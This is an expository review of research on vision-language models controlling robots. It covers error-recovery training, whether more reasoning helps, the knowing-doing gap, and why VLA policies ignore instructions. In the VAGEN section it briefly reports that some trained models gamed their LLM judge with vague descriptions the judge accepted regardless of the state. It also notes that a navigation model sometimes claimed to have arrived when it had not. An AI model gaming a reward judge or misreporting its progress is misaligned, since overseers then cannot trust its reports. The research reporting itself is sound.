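*Replan for Error Recovery* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, October 2026) trained a small VLM with 2 billion parameters to repair its errors. The simulator, ERR-Env, offers four commands: pick, place, home (which returns the arm to its resting position) and done. It can save and restore any state, so an episode can begin just after an error. The researchers prepared three kinds of error: a misplaced object, an arm blocking the camera's view, and a missing object that the task needs.

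The model first learned by imitation from 65,000 examples, some of which showed recoveries. It then practised in the simulator and received a reward after every action. For picking and placing, the main part of the reward is

$$R_t = q(s_{t+1}) - q(s_t), \qquad q(s) = \text{progress}(s) - \text{penalty}(s)$$

where the penalty counts errors such as misplaced objects and grasps of irrelevant ones. Moving a misplaced object out of the wrong container lowers the penalty, so it earns a reward even if it brings the task no closer to completion. Returning the arm to its resting position earns a reward if more objects become visible. Other rewards cover locating objects in the image, giving valid commands and finishing the task.

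The training method compares each action only with others of the same type, for example a pick with other picks and not with a command to stop. As in DAgger, the model trains on situations that its own actions lead to, but a program scores the outcome, so no expert has to supply the right action.

The accompanying test, ERR-Bench, contains 1,503 starting situations from tasks that were not in the training data. A third of these situations come just after an error.

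| | Tasks completed | Completed without errors | Starting error repaired | Repaired, then completed without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, imitation only | 19.0% | 10.6% | 42.5% | 8.6% |
| Small model, after practice | 34.1% | 20.9% | 65.5% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 15.4% | 49.1% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 55.2% | 27.2% | 57.7% | 26.6% |

After practice, the small model repaired more errors than either of the large ones. About 70% of the improvement came from blocked views, where its repair rate rose from 41% to 89%. The remedy for a blocked view is always the same command, home. The gains were smaller for misplaced objects (27% to 40%) and missing ones (60% to 67%). The comparison may understate the large models' ability to repair errors, because every model could use only 500 tokens for thinking.

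Repairing an error often didn't save the task. After repairing its first error, the trained model finished without further errors in only a third of episodes, and Qwen3.8-Max did so in just under half. The simple formula accounts for this, because a repair removes one failure but every remaining step can still go wrong.

Further experiments show which parts of the training mattered. When the model practised without error situations, it repaired 39% of errors, slightly fewer than before it practised. Without penalties for errors, it still completed 32% of tasks but only 2.8% without errors, so it had learned to make progress without avoiding errors. When a reward for the whole episode replaced the rewards for single actions, the model completed only 11% of tasks, fewer than before it practised. A reward for the whole episode doesn't indicate which action caused an error and which one fixed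 it.

Some of the improvement carried over to a real robot arm, in tests with ten trials per task. When the arm blocked the camera, the model never moved it out of the way before practice, but did so 79% of the time afterwards. Its progress rose from 45% to 55% on tasks with a misplaced object, and from 45% to 70% on tasks with a missing object. RoboBrain2.5-8B, a larger model without this training, made about as much progress on both, but avoided wrong grasps and placements in far fewer trials.

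ERR-Env covers only simple forms of recovery. The model chooses what to pick up and where to put it, but other software controls the arm, so the model never has to correct a slipping grip or reduce force when a part jams. Wang and colleagues trained only this small model, in one simulator and on pick-and-place tasks, so it is unclear how much the same practice would help larger models.

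## Whether more reasoning helps

In the error-recovery test, even the large models could use only 500 tokens for thinking, so a larger reasoning budget might have improved their results. In other experiments, more thinking has helped some models find their way through buildings and streets, but it has helped less with handling objects. Models that reason better than others usually also act better when they control the robot themselves, but not reliably when researchers retrain them into robot policies.

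### One model with several budgets

Berman and colleagues ran the Embody suite with no reasoning, with a fixed budget of 20,000 tokens, and with two adaptive settings, low and maximum, in which the model decides how much to think. On the navigation tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's score stayed between 37.8 and 40.4 out of 100 with no reasoning, the fixed budget and the adaptive maximum. Opus 4.7's score varied by 4 points across the same three settings.

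Claude Mythos Preview was the exception, scoring 40.2 at adaptive low, 49 with the fixed budget and 54.1 at the adaptive maximum. The 14-point range overstates what reasoning adds, because almost every model that offered adaptive low scored worst at that setting, even lower than with no reasoning.

On the other tasks, more reasoning generally made little difference or lowered scores. Newer models did worse on the simple balancing devices when they had a larger reasoning budget. When models wrote code to make legged robots balance and walk, only GPT-5.4 clearly benefited. With the robot arm, the budget had little effect on the Claude models' scores, but extra reasoning seemed to lower scores across all models. Many of the differences were within the margin of error.

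Berman and colleagues conjecture that models may overcomplicate controllers that ought to be short on the simple devices, and that on legged robots, planning may help but make quick reactions worse. High reasoning made turns much longer, typically 15 to 60 seconds for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, compared with 5 to 15 seconds for most turns with images and no reasoning. But delay is an unlikely cause, because the simulator paused for the legged robots and a fixed arm can hold still.

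*How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (Peng, Bu and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer split with two older models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus. Thinking before each action improved their planning and their descriptions of a simulated room, but made them less successful at turning the camera until a crosshair lay on an object and at walking up to an object they could already see. Peng and colleagues also suspect that reasoning complicates simple actions, but they did not test this.

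### Finding the way

The best evidence for longer thinking comes from navigation with newer models. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mine Odyssey*, used the video game Minecraft, in which players have rebuilt real places such as Midtown Manhattan and Buckingham Palace. In each of 180 tasks, the model has to visit between 2 and 12 named places in order, finding entrances, opening doors and climbing stairs on the way. Claude Opus 5 attempted every task at four levels of effort:

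| Effort | Tasks completed | Outdoor tasks | Indoor tasks | Average distance walked (blocks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 35.0% | 39.2% | 25.5% | 4,454 |
| Medium | 39.4% | 47.2% | 21.8% | 3,311 |
| High | 44.4% | 51.2% | 29.1% | 2,922 |
| Maximum | 50.6% | 58.4% | 32.7% | 2,020 |

At maximum effort, the model walked less than half as far as at low effort in a similar number of turns, so it wandered less. It improved even though Minecraft kept running while it thought. However, walking the wrong way in a peaceful Minecraft world only wastes time, whereas a robot that starts to fall must react immediately.

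The choice of model mattered more than the reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra completed 85.6% of the tasks at medium effort, while Claude Opus 5.5 completed 73.9% at maximum effort.

In *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026) had Astra follow written directions through simulated buildings, in steps of 25 centimetres and turns of 15 degrees. An attempt succeeded if Astra stopped within 3 metres of the goal. Over three runs of the same 100 tasks, the success rate rose from 75.7% at medium reasoning effort to 81.3% at ultra, the highest setting. The share of attempts that came within 3 metres at any point rose from 80.7% to 83.7%, so about half of the gain came from reaching the goal more often and the rest from stopping there more reliably.

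Eight of the 100 tasks failed in all six runs and 62 always succeeded, so the extra effort affected only the rest. On those 30 tasks, the success rate rose from about 46% to 64%. In some of the remaining failures, the model claimed to have arrived when it had not, even at the ultra setting.

### Handling objects

More reasoning helps less consistently when models control robot arms. In *From Reasoning to Action*, Espinola, Zhang and Xiang (2026) tested six recent models at three levels of reasoning effort on LIBERO-10, the ten longest tasks in the LIBERO set. The models gave target positions for the robot's hand, and the simulator waited for each command. More effort generally raised success rates, but the benefit varied between models. The highest success rate was only 44%, achieved by GPT-6 Astra. Each model ran 100 episodes at each effort level, so two success rates near 40% would have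 to differ by about 14 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

In *Show-Harness* (2026), more reasoning effort mainly removed unnecessary steps and barely raised the success rate. It also made GPT-5.6 Sol take 3.4 times as long. Most errors occurred during precise grasping and placing, and drawing boxes around the targets improved performance. Longer reasoning had helped some models locate targets on screens, but it apparently did little to improve precision here.

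Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, measured the effect of effort on programming a robot. Models wrote programs for five simulated tasks, such as plugging in a USB-C connector and hanging up a tool, then revised them twice after seeing how they failed. The table shows Claude Opus 5's success rates:

| Effort | First program | After one revision | After two revisions |
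|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 57% | 67% | 74% |
| High | 41% | 62% | 81% |
| Extra high | 45% | 64% | 74% |

The low-effort setting started ahead almost entirely because of the USB-C task, where it scored 60% and the other two settings scored zero. Those two then caught up because they gained more from feedback. With about five runs per task, these results show no consistent benefit from higher reasoning effort.

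Other models differed much more in how well they used the feedback. GPT-6 Astra improved from 43% to 48% and Claude Fable 5.1 from 44% to 64%, although both started close to Opus 5 at its extra-high setting. Chen and colleagues conclude that writing a first program and repairing it are different abilities.

### Thinking instead of looking

More reasoning can also have mixed effects in software and web tasks. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), a test of software tool use, higher reasoning effort raised the share of episodes that Gemini 3.1 Pro completed from 55% to 100%. A web agent in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) scored 24.3% with 256 thinking tokens and 32.5% with 8,192, but only about 26% with 16,384.

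*The Danger of Overthinking* (2025) proposes a reason for such declines. The reasoning models in that study tended to rely on imagining what an action would do rather than trying it. Their earlier reasoning also stayed in the prompt, where it could distort how they interpreted new observations. If this is right, thinking should do the most harm where imagined outcomes are least accurate, such as when objects touch or slip. The studies of robot arms do not test this directly, because they vary the amount of thinking without measuring whether the model ignored what it saw.

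### Knowing the right choice and taking another

More reasoning also helps little if the model does not act on its conclusion, a failure researchers call the knowing-doing gap. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap with a text game in which the model repeatedly presses one of several buttons. The rewards are random, but their average differs between buttons. To do well, the model has to try unfamiliar buttons as well as press the ones that have given the best rewards.

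A standard strategy, the upper confidence bound (UCB), gives each button a score and presses the one with the highest. A common form is

$$\text{UCB}(a) = \bar r_a + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_a}}$$

where $\bar r_a$ is the average reward from button $a$ so far, $n_a$ is how often the player has pressed it, and $t$ is the total number of presses. Suppose that after 20 presses, red has paid an average of 0.5 over ten presses and blue 0.3 over two. Red scores 1.27 and blue 2.03, so the rule chooses blue, because two presses say little about its true average. A button that nobody has pressed gets an unlimited score and comes first.

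Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B, a Google language model, to write out the UCB rule, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. Even when the calculation was correct, it took the greedy choice 58% of the time and the right one only 21%. The exact greedy share is uncertain because the paper's introduction gives it as 64%, but the gap is large with either figure.

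The researchers define the greedy choice as the button with the highest score among those already tried. It can differ from the right choice only when the model has never pressed the right button. The result therefore shows that the models explore too little, which is a narrower problem than a general failure to act on knowledge. In a further experiment, having the models try every button once at the start helped more than any other method of encouraging exploration, and the 27B model did almost as well as UCB.

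To address this, the researchers used reinforcement learning. The model wrote out its reasoning and chose a button, and training reinforced the reasoning and choices that led to higher rewards. After training, the 2B version tried 12% more of the buttons. A bonus for pressing untried buttons raised the share it tried from 50% to 70%. Similar training on noughts and crosses raised its average result against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win and −1 a loss. It also learned to draw against a strong search program that had previously beaten it almost every time.

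Reasoning mattered during this training. Without written reasoning, the trained 2B model barely matched an untrained one that reasoned. Doubling the reasoning budget from 256 to 512 tokens brought the trained 2B model level with the trained 9B model. The researchers measured the gap in the 27B model but trained only the 2B and 9B models, so they did not show how far training closes that gap.

*PaperGuide* (2026) measured the gap before and after training, using a version of the game with three buttons. Qwen 2.5 7B acted on its correct calculations 41.6% of the time before it was trained to read scientific papers and 50.3% after. Pressing buttons at random would give 33%. The model calculated correctly in only 13.7% of cases before training and 16.5% after, so wrong calculations were a larger problem than failure to act on correct ones.

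All these models are small or old, and the game has no images. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* examines a slightly newer model, gpt-oss-20b, in a text maze with a key and a locked door. It estimates the model's belief $q$ about its state from the model's internal activity, and the value $g$ it places on each state from its past choices. The gap for an action $a$ is

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

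where $T(s,a)$ is the state that the action leads to. $R$ is zero if the model takes the best action given its own beliefs and values. Reasoning lowered the average from 0.467 to 0.268, even though the model's position became harder to read from its internal activity. Reasoning therefore seems to have improved how the model used its information, without giving it a clearer picture of where it was.

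These figures are rough because the estimated values predicted only 29% of the model's choices among four directions before reasoning and 45% after. Individual failures are easier to interpret. In three cases where the model walked into a wall, it correctly reported that the way was blocked but chose that direction anyway.

In the same study, the researchers interrupted the reasoning and forced a choice. They found that the preferred action had typically stopped changing about halfway through, which may explain why a larger reasoning budget often makes so little difference.

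A robot system has additional stages at which a correct judgement can fail to produce the right action. In *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?* (2026), Astra correctly judged that the robot had finished turning and still had to go through a doorway, but the system kept turning and never went through. Similarly, *Do What You Say* (2025) reports that VLAs that write a plan before they move often plan correctly, and that the main difficulty is getting their movements to follow the plan.

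### Coding skill and robot control

Comparing different models gives a more positive answer about reasoning. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot tests into one rating per model. A lead of $d$ points means that a model outscores its rival on the same test with odds of

$$10^{d/400}$$

to one, so 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one. Across 21 language models, the rating had a rank correlation of 0.81 with average results on 13 coding tests. Since these models control robots by writing code, a connection is unsurprising. Newer models also tend to be better at most things, so the correlation does not show that coding skill causes the better control.

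The newest leaders did much better than their coding skill predicts. Playground fitted a trend to the 13 models released before October 2026 and compared later models with it. GPT-6.2 Astra was 382 points above the trend, which multiplies its odds by about nine, and Claude Fable 5.2 was 190 points above, which multiplies its odds by three. Earlier models typically lay within 90 to 160 points of the trend.

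General intelligence does not explain the difference either. When Playground also accounted for Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, Astra and Fable were still 362 and 186 points above the trend. The pattern also does not hold for every new model. Between Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, the average coding percentile rose from 64 to 84, but the robot rating rose by only 70 points. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the percentile rose from 79 to 86 and the rating rose by 317 points.

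Even a large improvement in coding by the best models could barely raise their percentiles, which are already near the maximum. This limit is unlikely to explain most of Astra's lead, because Carbon has nearly the same percentile and lies close to the trend.

Playground believes that the leading labs are training their models specifically to use robots. It infers this from the ratings and acknowledges that public results are not enough to identify the cause. Better vision or a better sense of three-dimensional space could produce the same pattern, since coding tests measure neither. Playground also sells evaluations of robot models, so it has a commercial interest in the claim that other tests don't capture robot skill.

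### A good model as the base of a robot policy

General ability is a much less reliable guide to performance when researchers turn a VLM into a VLA. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) added the same small network to each of nine open-weight VLMs, increasing its size by less than 1%, and trained the whole model on robot data. They compared the resulting policies' performance with the original models' scores on general tests, mostly questions about images. The table shows results for five of the models and correlations across all nine. The Calvin column shows how many of five successive tasks the robot completes, and the other two columns show success rates.

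| Base model | Parameters | Calvin | SimplerEnv | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 2.1 billion | 4.14 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 8.8 billion | 4.04 | 58.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 31.1 billion | 4.08 | 44.8% | 46.8% |
| PaliGemma 2 | 3.0 billion | 3.41 | 57.3% | 46.2% |
| Kosmos-2 | 1.7 billion | 3.10 | 60.4% | 55.0% |
| Correlation with general scores | | 0.84 | −0.36 | −0.19 |

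The two negative correlations do not show that better VLMs make worse robot policies, because with nine models, chance is a plausible explanation for any correlation weaker than about 0.67 in either direction. The positive correlation mostly reflects a difference between model families. All six Qwen models beat the other three on Calvin, but the smallest Qwen model did best. Zhang and colleagues also had to estimate the general ability of the PaliGemma models and Kosmos-2 from a narrower set of tests.

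Starting from a pretrained VLM still produces a far better policy than starting from random weights. Qwen2.5-VL 3B scored 3.86 on Calvin with pretrained weights and 1.38 with random ones. However, improving a VLM's answers about robots and space did not improve the policy. Extra training raised the same model's pointing accuracy by about 20% and its score on questions about robot actions by 60%, but the resulting policies scored slightly lower on Calvin, at 3.78 and 3.76.

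Training the image encoder mattered more than training the language model. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL 4B to predict robot actions from real photographs, then built a policy from it with the encoder frozen. Success on SimplerEnv rose from 27.6% to 45.7% when the earlier training updated the encoder, but only to 28.0% when it updated just the language model. The original image vectors apparently lacked details that a robot needs but that questions about images rarely require.

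Playground's and VLM4VLA's results can both be right, because they measure different uses of a model. The models in Playground's index reason about what to do while they control the robot, so better reasoning can improve each decision. In VLM4VLA, the added network computes the movement directly from the model's internal activity, and the model never writes out its reasoning. Training on robot data also changes the model's weights, so some abilities that general tests measure may go unused or disappear.

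The studies also differ in the range of models they tested. Playground's 21 models include the strongest available, while Zhang and colleagues compared fairly small ones, and correlations are usually weaker among models of similar ability. The studies use different predictors too. Writing a working program takes many dependent steps, while answering a question about an image often takes one.

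## Training models on actions and interaction

The last explanation of the gap is that VLMs get too little training on actions and their results. They learn mostly from text and from still images paired with text. Such data shows what a full dishwasher looks like, but rarely what happens to a plate when someone pushes it. If this is the main problem, adding the missing training should improve models sharply, and the improvement should carry over to tasks they have not practised.

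### Copying and practising

The simplest method is imitation. A person or a program completes a task, and a recording stores the history $H_t$ and the chosen action $a_t^{*}$ at every step. Training then adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to make those actions more likely, by minimising

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t^{*} \mid H_t)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to an action. A step adds 2.3 to the loss if the model gave the demonstrated action a probability of 10%, and only 0.1 if it gave it 90%.

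In reinforcement learning, the model acts for itself and the environment rewards the result. As with recovery training, a single reward for the whole episode doesn't show which turns were responsible. A common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), therefore trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward still to come. Each action's advantage $A_t$ measures how much better things went than the critic expected:

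$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda A_{t+1}$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward, $V_t$ is the critic's prediction, and $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are numbers up to 1 that reduce the weight of later events. If the critic predicts a reward of 4 before an action and 7 after it, $\delta_t$ is 3 (with $\gamma = 1$ and no immediate reward). PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, but limits how much a probability can change in one update.

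Another algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has no critic. It runs several attempts at the same task and compares each attempt's total reward with the group's average. When every attempt fails, the rewards are all the same and the model learns nothing. With groups of eight attempts, a model that succeeds 5% of the time fails every attempt in 66% of groups. *PIVOT* (2026) reports this problem across five tests of VLM agents. *PIVOT* also examines a method in which a model learns from its own better-informed answers, and attributes most of the gains to rewinding the environment to the decisive step, which is impossible with a physical robot.

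### Demonstrations that show how things work

For each of VisGym's 17 environments, Wang and colleagues wrote a program that solves the task with the same commands the models use. They trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B to imitate the successful solutions, leaving out any that began from a test situation. On most tasks, the trained models beat all the frontier models in the study.

The comparison is uneven because the small models had been trained on these puzzles, while the frontier models had only the instructions. It shows that a 7B model can learn the tasks, but not that it learned to act in general. The harder versions are a better test, since all the demonstrations came from easy ones. After training, Qwen2.5-VL succeeded in 59% of easy episodes across seven tasks and the newer Qwen3-VL 8B in 64%, but on the hard versions Qwen3-VL succeeded almost twice as often as Qwen2.5-VL. A model's earlier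 training apparently affects how far its training on actions carries over to harder tasks.

The kind of demonstration also mattered. In the matchstick rotation task, the model doesn't know in advance how far a command will move the stick. Some demonstrations used three moves towards the target. Others also used three moves, but the first two were one unit each, to show the effect of a unit, and the third went to the target. The success rate was 32.9% with the first kind and 70.0% with the second.

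Suppose a command of one unit moves the stick 12 pixels and the target is 90 pixels away. The right command is 7.5 units, but the model can't work this out from the images until the stick has moved. A program that knows the scale can issue the right command immediately, but a model that copies the program learns to guess. After a test move of one unit, the model can see that the stick moved 12 pixels and calculate the rest. The less successful demonstrations also showed the effects of earlier moves, but the model had to work out the scale from irregular numbers.

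Wang and colleagues found the same in a task where the model had to rotate a 3D object into a given position. The model learned more from demonstrations that first turned the object fully around each axis, showing its hidden sides, than from those that went straight to the solution. When the researchers continued training on the direct solutions, performance fell again, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement.

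### Rewarding accurate descriptions and predictions

Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for how well it understands the situation. *VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL 3B on five kinds of task: pushing boxes onto targets (Sokoban), crossing a grid with holes (FrozenLake), finding objects in a simulated home, handling objects with a simulated arm, and writing code that redraws an image. It compared several formats for what the model writes before each action, measuring success rates on the first four tasks and similarity to the original image on the fifth.

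| | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Finding objects | Robot arm | Drawing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| Trained without reasoning | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| Trained with free reasoning | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Describes the present state | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Predicts the next state | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
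| Does both | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Does both, with full VAGEN training | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5, without this training | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Descriptions of the present helped most with finding objects, and predictions helped most with the arm. The full training adds a reward for accuracy. The simulator supplies the true state as text, such as the positions of the boxes, and another language model judges how well the trained model's statements match it. The reward for each turn is

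$$r_t = \beta_s\, m(\hat s_t, s_t) + \beta_w\, m(\hat s_{t+1}, s_{t+1}) + r_t^{\text{format}} + R(s_t, a_t)$$

where $\hat s_t$ is the model's description, $\hat s_{t+1}$ is its prediction, and $m$ scores each match from 0 to 1. Both weights $\beta$ are 0.5, so a correct description followed by a wrong prediction earns 0.5. The other terms reward the required format and completing the task.

The algorithm is a form of PPO that assigns credit in two stages. It first calculates an advantage for each turn, treating the whole turn as one step in the formulas above. It then assigns that advantage to the turn's last token and passes it back through the turn's other tokens. Ordinary PPO passes a single reward from the end of the episode back through every token. If $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.99, a surprise at the end keeps 82% of its weight over 20 steps but practically none over 2,000, the length of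 an episode with 20 turns of 100 tokens.

Training also has to skip image tokens, because the model did not generate them. Ordinary PPO, which does not skip them, averaged only 0.26, even with descriptions and predictions.

The arm results are imprecise. The success rate on each of the four arm jobs is a multiple of one eighth, which suggests only eight test episodes per job. If so, the rise from 0.91 to 0.97 amounts to two more successes in 32 episodes. The prompt for the arm also listed the objects' positions, so the model did not have to locate them. Some models learned to exploit the judge by writing general descriptions that it accepted regardless of the state.

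GRPO reached only 0.20 on Sokoban in these experiments, but in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) it raised success from 13% to 80% on Sokoban and from 16% to 78% on FrozenLake. The trained agents also improved more than models trained by imitation at answering questions about the images. The paper attributes the improvement to attention rather than to better perception.

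Later work has changed the training signal or the environment in which the model practises. *Hybrid Advantage Estimation with Unified Critic for VLM Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines turn-level and token-level advantages under a single critic. *What You Think is What You See* (2026) adds a curiosity reward to encourage exploration. In *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026), the agent practises partly inside a learned world model. For the arm, the world model is trained on 20,000 recorded episodes of random actions and then simulates three steps at a time. The agent also continues to collect some real episodes.

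### Turning a VLM into a VLA

VisGym and VAGEN train models to write commands, but a VLA has to produce movements. The simplest way is to turn each movement into tokens. For each dimension of the action, such as the hand's sideways shift, *MolmoAct Action Reasoning Models that can Reason in Space* (Lee, Duan and colleagues, 2025) takes the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles in the training data and divides it into 256 equal bins. If that range is 10 centimetres, each bin is about 0.4 millimetres wide. An arm action with seven numbers becomes seven tokens, which the model learns to predict by imitation.

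Earlier VLAs used unrelated tokens for neighbouring bins, so the model had to learn from scratch that bin 100 is close to bin 101. Lee and colleagues assigned similar symbols to neighbouring bins and report that this cut training time substantially.

Many newer VLAs produce continuous numbers instead, according to Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models*. In flow matching, an added network starts with random numbers and turns them into a short sequence of actions in small steps:

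$$\mathbf{A}^{\tau+\delta} = \mathbf{A}^{\tau} + \delta\, v$$

where $\mathbf{A}^\tau$ is the unfinished sequence, $\delta$ is the step size, and $v$ is the direction that the network has learned to move in, given the images and the instruction. This gives smoother movements than bins, and the network produces all the actions in the sequence together.

### High scores without following the instruction

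Trained policies do extremely well on standard tests. π0.5, for example, completes around 95% of LIBERO's simulated tasks. But policies can achieve much of this success without understanding the instructions.

If a certain table layout always comes with the instruction to put the bowl on the plate, a policy that ignores the words and always moves the bowl to the plate will match every demonstration and pass every test. Ignoring the instruction does not increase the training loss, because the picture already determines the task.

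*LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, March 2026) tested this by keeping LIBERO's layouts but changing the requested tasks, and checked that every new task was physically possible.

| What π0.5 had to do | Tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Original task | 40 | 93.8% |
| Open a drawer instead of moving a bowl | 3 | 31.7% |
| Move a different kind of object | 38 | 29.3% |
| Move a different bowl, identified by its position | 5 | 11.0% |
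| Put the object somewhere else | 13 | 0% |

π0.5 failed all 100 attempts when the instruction named the stove instead of the plate. Some of its success on the other new tasks may come from their similarity to tasks it had practised.

More varied training data helped on a small scale. After Hou and Zhao trained π0.5 on 56 demonstrations of one new task, its success rate rose from 4% to 90%. Training on five new tasks and one old one raised success on the new tasks from 0% to 28%, but only to 4% when all 40 original tasks were mixed in. Hou and Zhao conclude that the original data diluted the new examples. They used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, so the experiments don't show whether full training would do better.

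### Instructions as labels

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, measure how much a scene leaves open. If scene type $s$ appears with $K_s$ equally common tasks, and there are $K$ tasks overall, the scene entropy is

$$H = \sum_s \frac{K_s}{K} \log_2 K_s$$

The entropy of the tasks in a scene is 0 bits if the scene has one task and 4 bits if it has 16. LIBERO has 0.88 bits, and RoboFollow's training data has 3.78. In a scene with 16 tasks, a policy that ignores the instruction would choose the right task about 6% of the time.

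Guo and colleagues trained nine policies on such scenes and scored whether they attempted the right action separately from whether they completed it. In the tests of spatial relations, π0.5 attempted the right action 99% of the time with the instruction and only 16% without it, so it had learned to use the words. But when the objects swapped places and the instruction stayed the same, its score fell to 45.5%, and that of its predecessor, π0, fell from 98.2% to zero. The policies seem to have associated each instruction with a practised movement.

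The score counts a correct attempt even if the grasp fails, so clumsy movement alone does not explain these failures. In a small trial on a real robot, π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts with familiar instructions and 6 of 40 with new ones, though the new instructions also involved different tasks.

Building a VLA on a better VLM does not necessarily close the perception-action gap. Qwen3-VL 4B answered 19 of 20 questions about one group of scenes correctly, while π0.5's own VLM answered at most three. Yet after the objects moved, a policy built on Qwen attempted the right thing in only 6% of cases, compared with 76% for π0.5. The comparison is not entirely fair, because π0.5 probably had much more prior robot training, but Qwen's correct answers still did not lead to correct actions.

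Training on questions and actions together did not help either, nor did LangForce, a method that strengthens the link between text and movement. Amplifying the instruction's influence while the robot acts made π0.5 worse even on familiar tasks. Using five wordings of each instruction instead of one helped somewhat, raising π0.5's score from 41.5% to 53.0% when both the layout and the instruction were new. Guo and colleagues did not test training on more varied layouts, which seems the most direct remedy for policies that memorise places.

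### Seeing an object and reaching elsewhere

A policy that reaches for the wrong place may have failed to find the object, or may have found it and moved elsewhere. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) separated these cases by swapping the requested object with another one and recording where the gripper first closed. Five of six VLAs almost always went to the place where the object had been during training. π0.5 reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

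The researchers then kept the scene the same and asked for a different object. Three policies still went to the original target, so they were following the scene. The three π models mostly went to where the newly requested object had stood during training, so they had used the instruction to recall a place rather than to find the object.

π0.5's attention from the object's name did follow the object to its new position. To check whether this information affected the movement, Zhang and colleagues blocked each of two routes from the instruction to the action in turn. One route runs through the image, where the words help pick out the object, and the other runs directly from the words to the movement. Under a stricter count that excluded lucky reaches, the unmodified model reached the moved object 29 times in 200 episodes, compared with 64 times with the direct route blocked and none with the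 image route blocked.

π0.5 was therefore using what it saw, but the direct route often overrode it. With the objects in their usual places, blocking the direct route left 199 of 200 reaches intact. Both routes lead to the same place there, which explains why ordinary tests did not reveal the conflict.

Zhang and colleagues turned this finding into a repair that needs no further training. At each step of flow matching, they compute the movement with and without each route, and replace the direction $v$ with

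$$\tilde v = v + a\,v_g - b\,v_d$$

where $v_g$ is the change caused by the image route and $v_d$ the change caused by the direct one. They set $a$ to 5 and $b$ to 1, which amplifies the former and cancels the latter. On a set of tasks with moved objects, π0.5 then reached the target in 52.6% of episodes instead of 22.0%, and completed the task in 40.8% instead of 16.6%. Success on the original LIBERO tasks fell only slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%.

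The method cannot supply information that the model lacks. For example, it did not help with a bottle of barbecue sauce, which π0.5's attention did not reliably pick out by name. RSS, which retrains the policy, did better on the same set, completing 54.8% of tasks. These improved results are still far below the scores with objects in their usual places.

### Drawing a path before moving

MolmoAct, the VLA that the Embody models supervised, puts two spatial steps between the instruction and the movement. Lee and colleagues trained it to write three things in order: a depth description $\mathbf{d}$, a path $\boldsymbol{\tau}$ and the action $\mathbf{a}$. Given an image $I$ and an instruction $T$, their joint probability is

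$$p(\mathbf{d}, \boldsymbol{\tau}, \mathbf{a} \mid I, T) = p(\mathbf{d} \mid I, T)\; p(\boldsymbol{\tau} \mid I, T, \mathbf{d})\; p(\mathbf{a} \mid I, T, \mathbf{d}, \boldsymbol{\tau})$$

The depth description has 100 tokens, each chosen from 128 possible codes. A separate network that estimates depth supplies the correct codes during training, so the model learns to infer distance from an ordinary colour image. The path has up to five points in the image, starting at the gripper's current position and marking where the gripper should go. The model writes the action only after producing the depth description and the path.

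A person can inspect MolmoAct's planned path before the arm moves and can draw a different one on the camera image for the robot to follow. Lee and colleagues found drawn lines more reliable than verbal corrections, since "a bit further left" does not specify a distance. MolmoAct completed 86.6% of LIBERO tasks and outperformed comparable models in tests under unfamiliar conditions. But a high LIBERO score is weak evidence that it follows instructions, and a model can also draw a path to a location it memorized in training.

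Writing more than 100 tokens before every action is slow. *Guide, Think, Act* (Ling, Lian and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a VLM update its reasoning at a low rate while a smaller network uses the latest reasoning to produce movements at a higher rate. A person who sees that the model has chosen the wrong object can also correct it with a point or a box. A single such hint substantially raised success in ambiguous scenes, but the person then does the hardest part of locating the target.

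### What training adds and what it can remove

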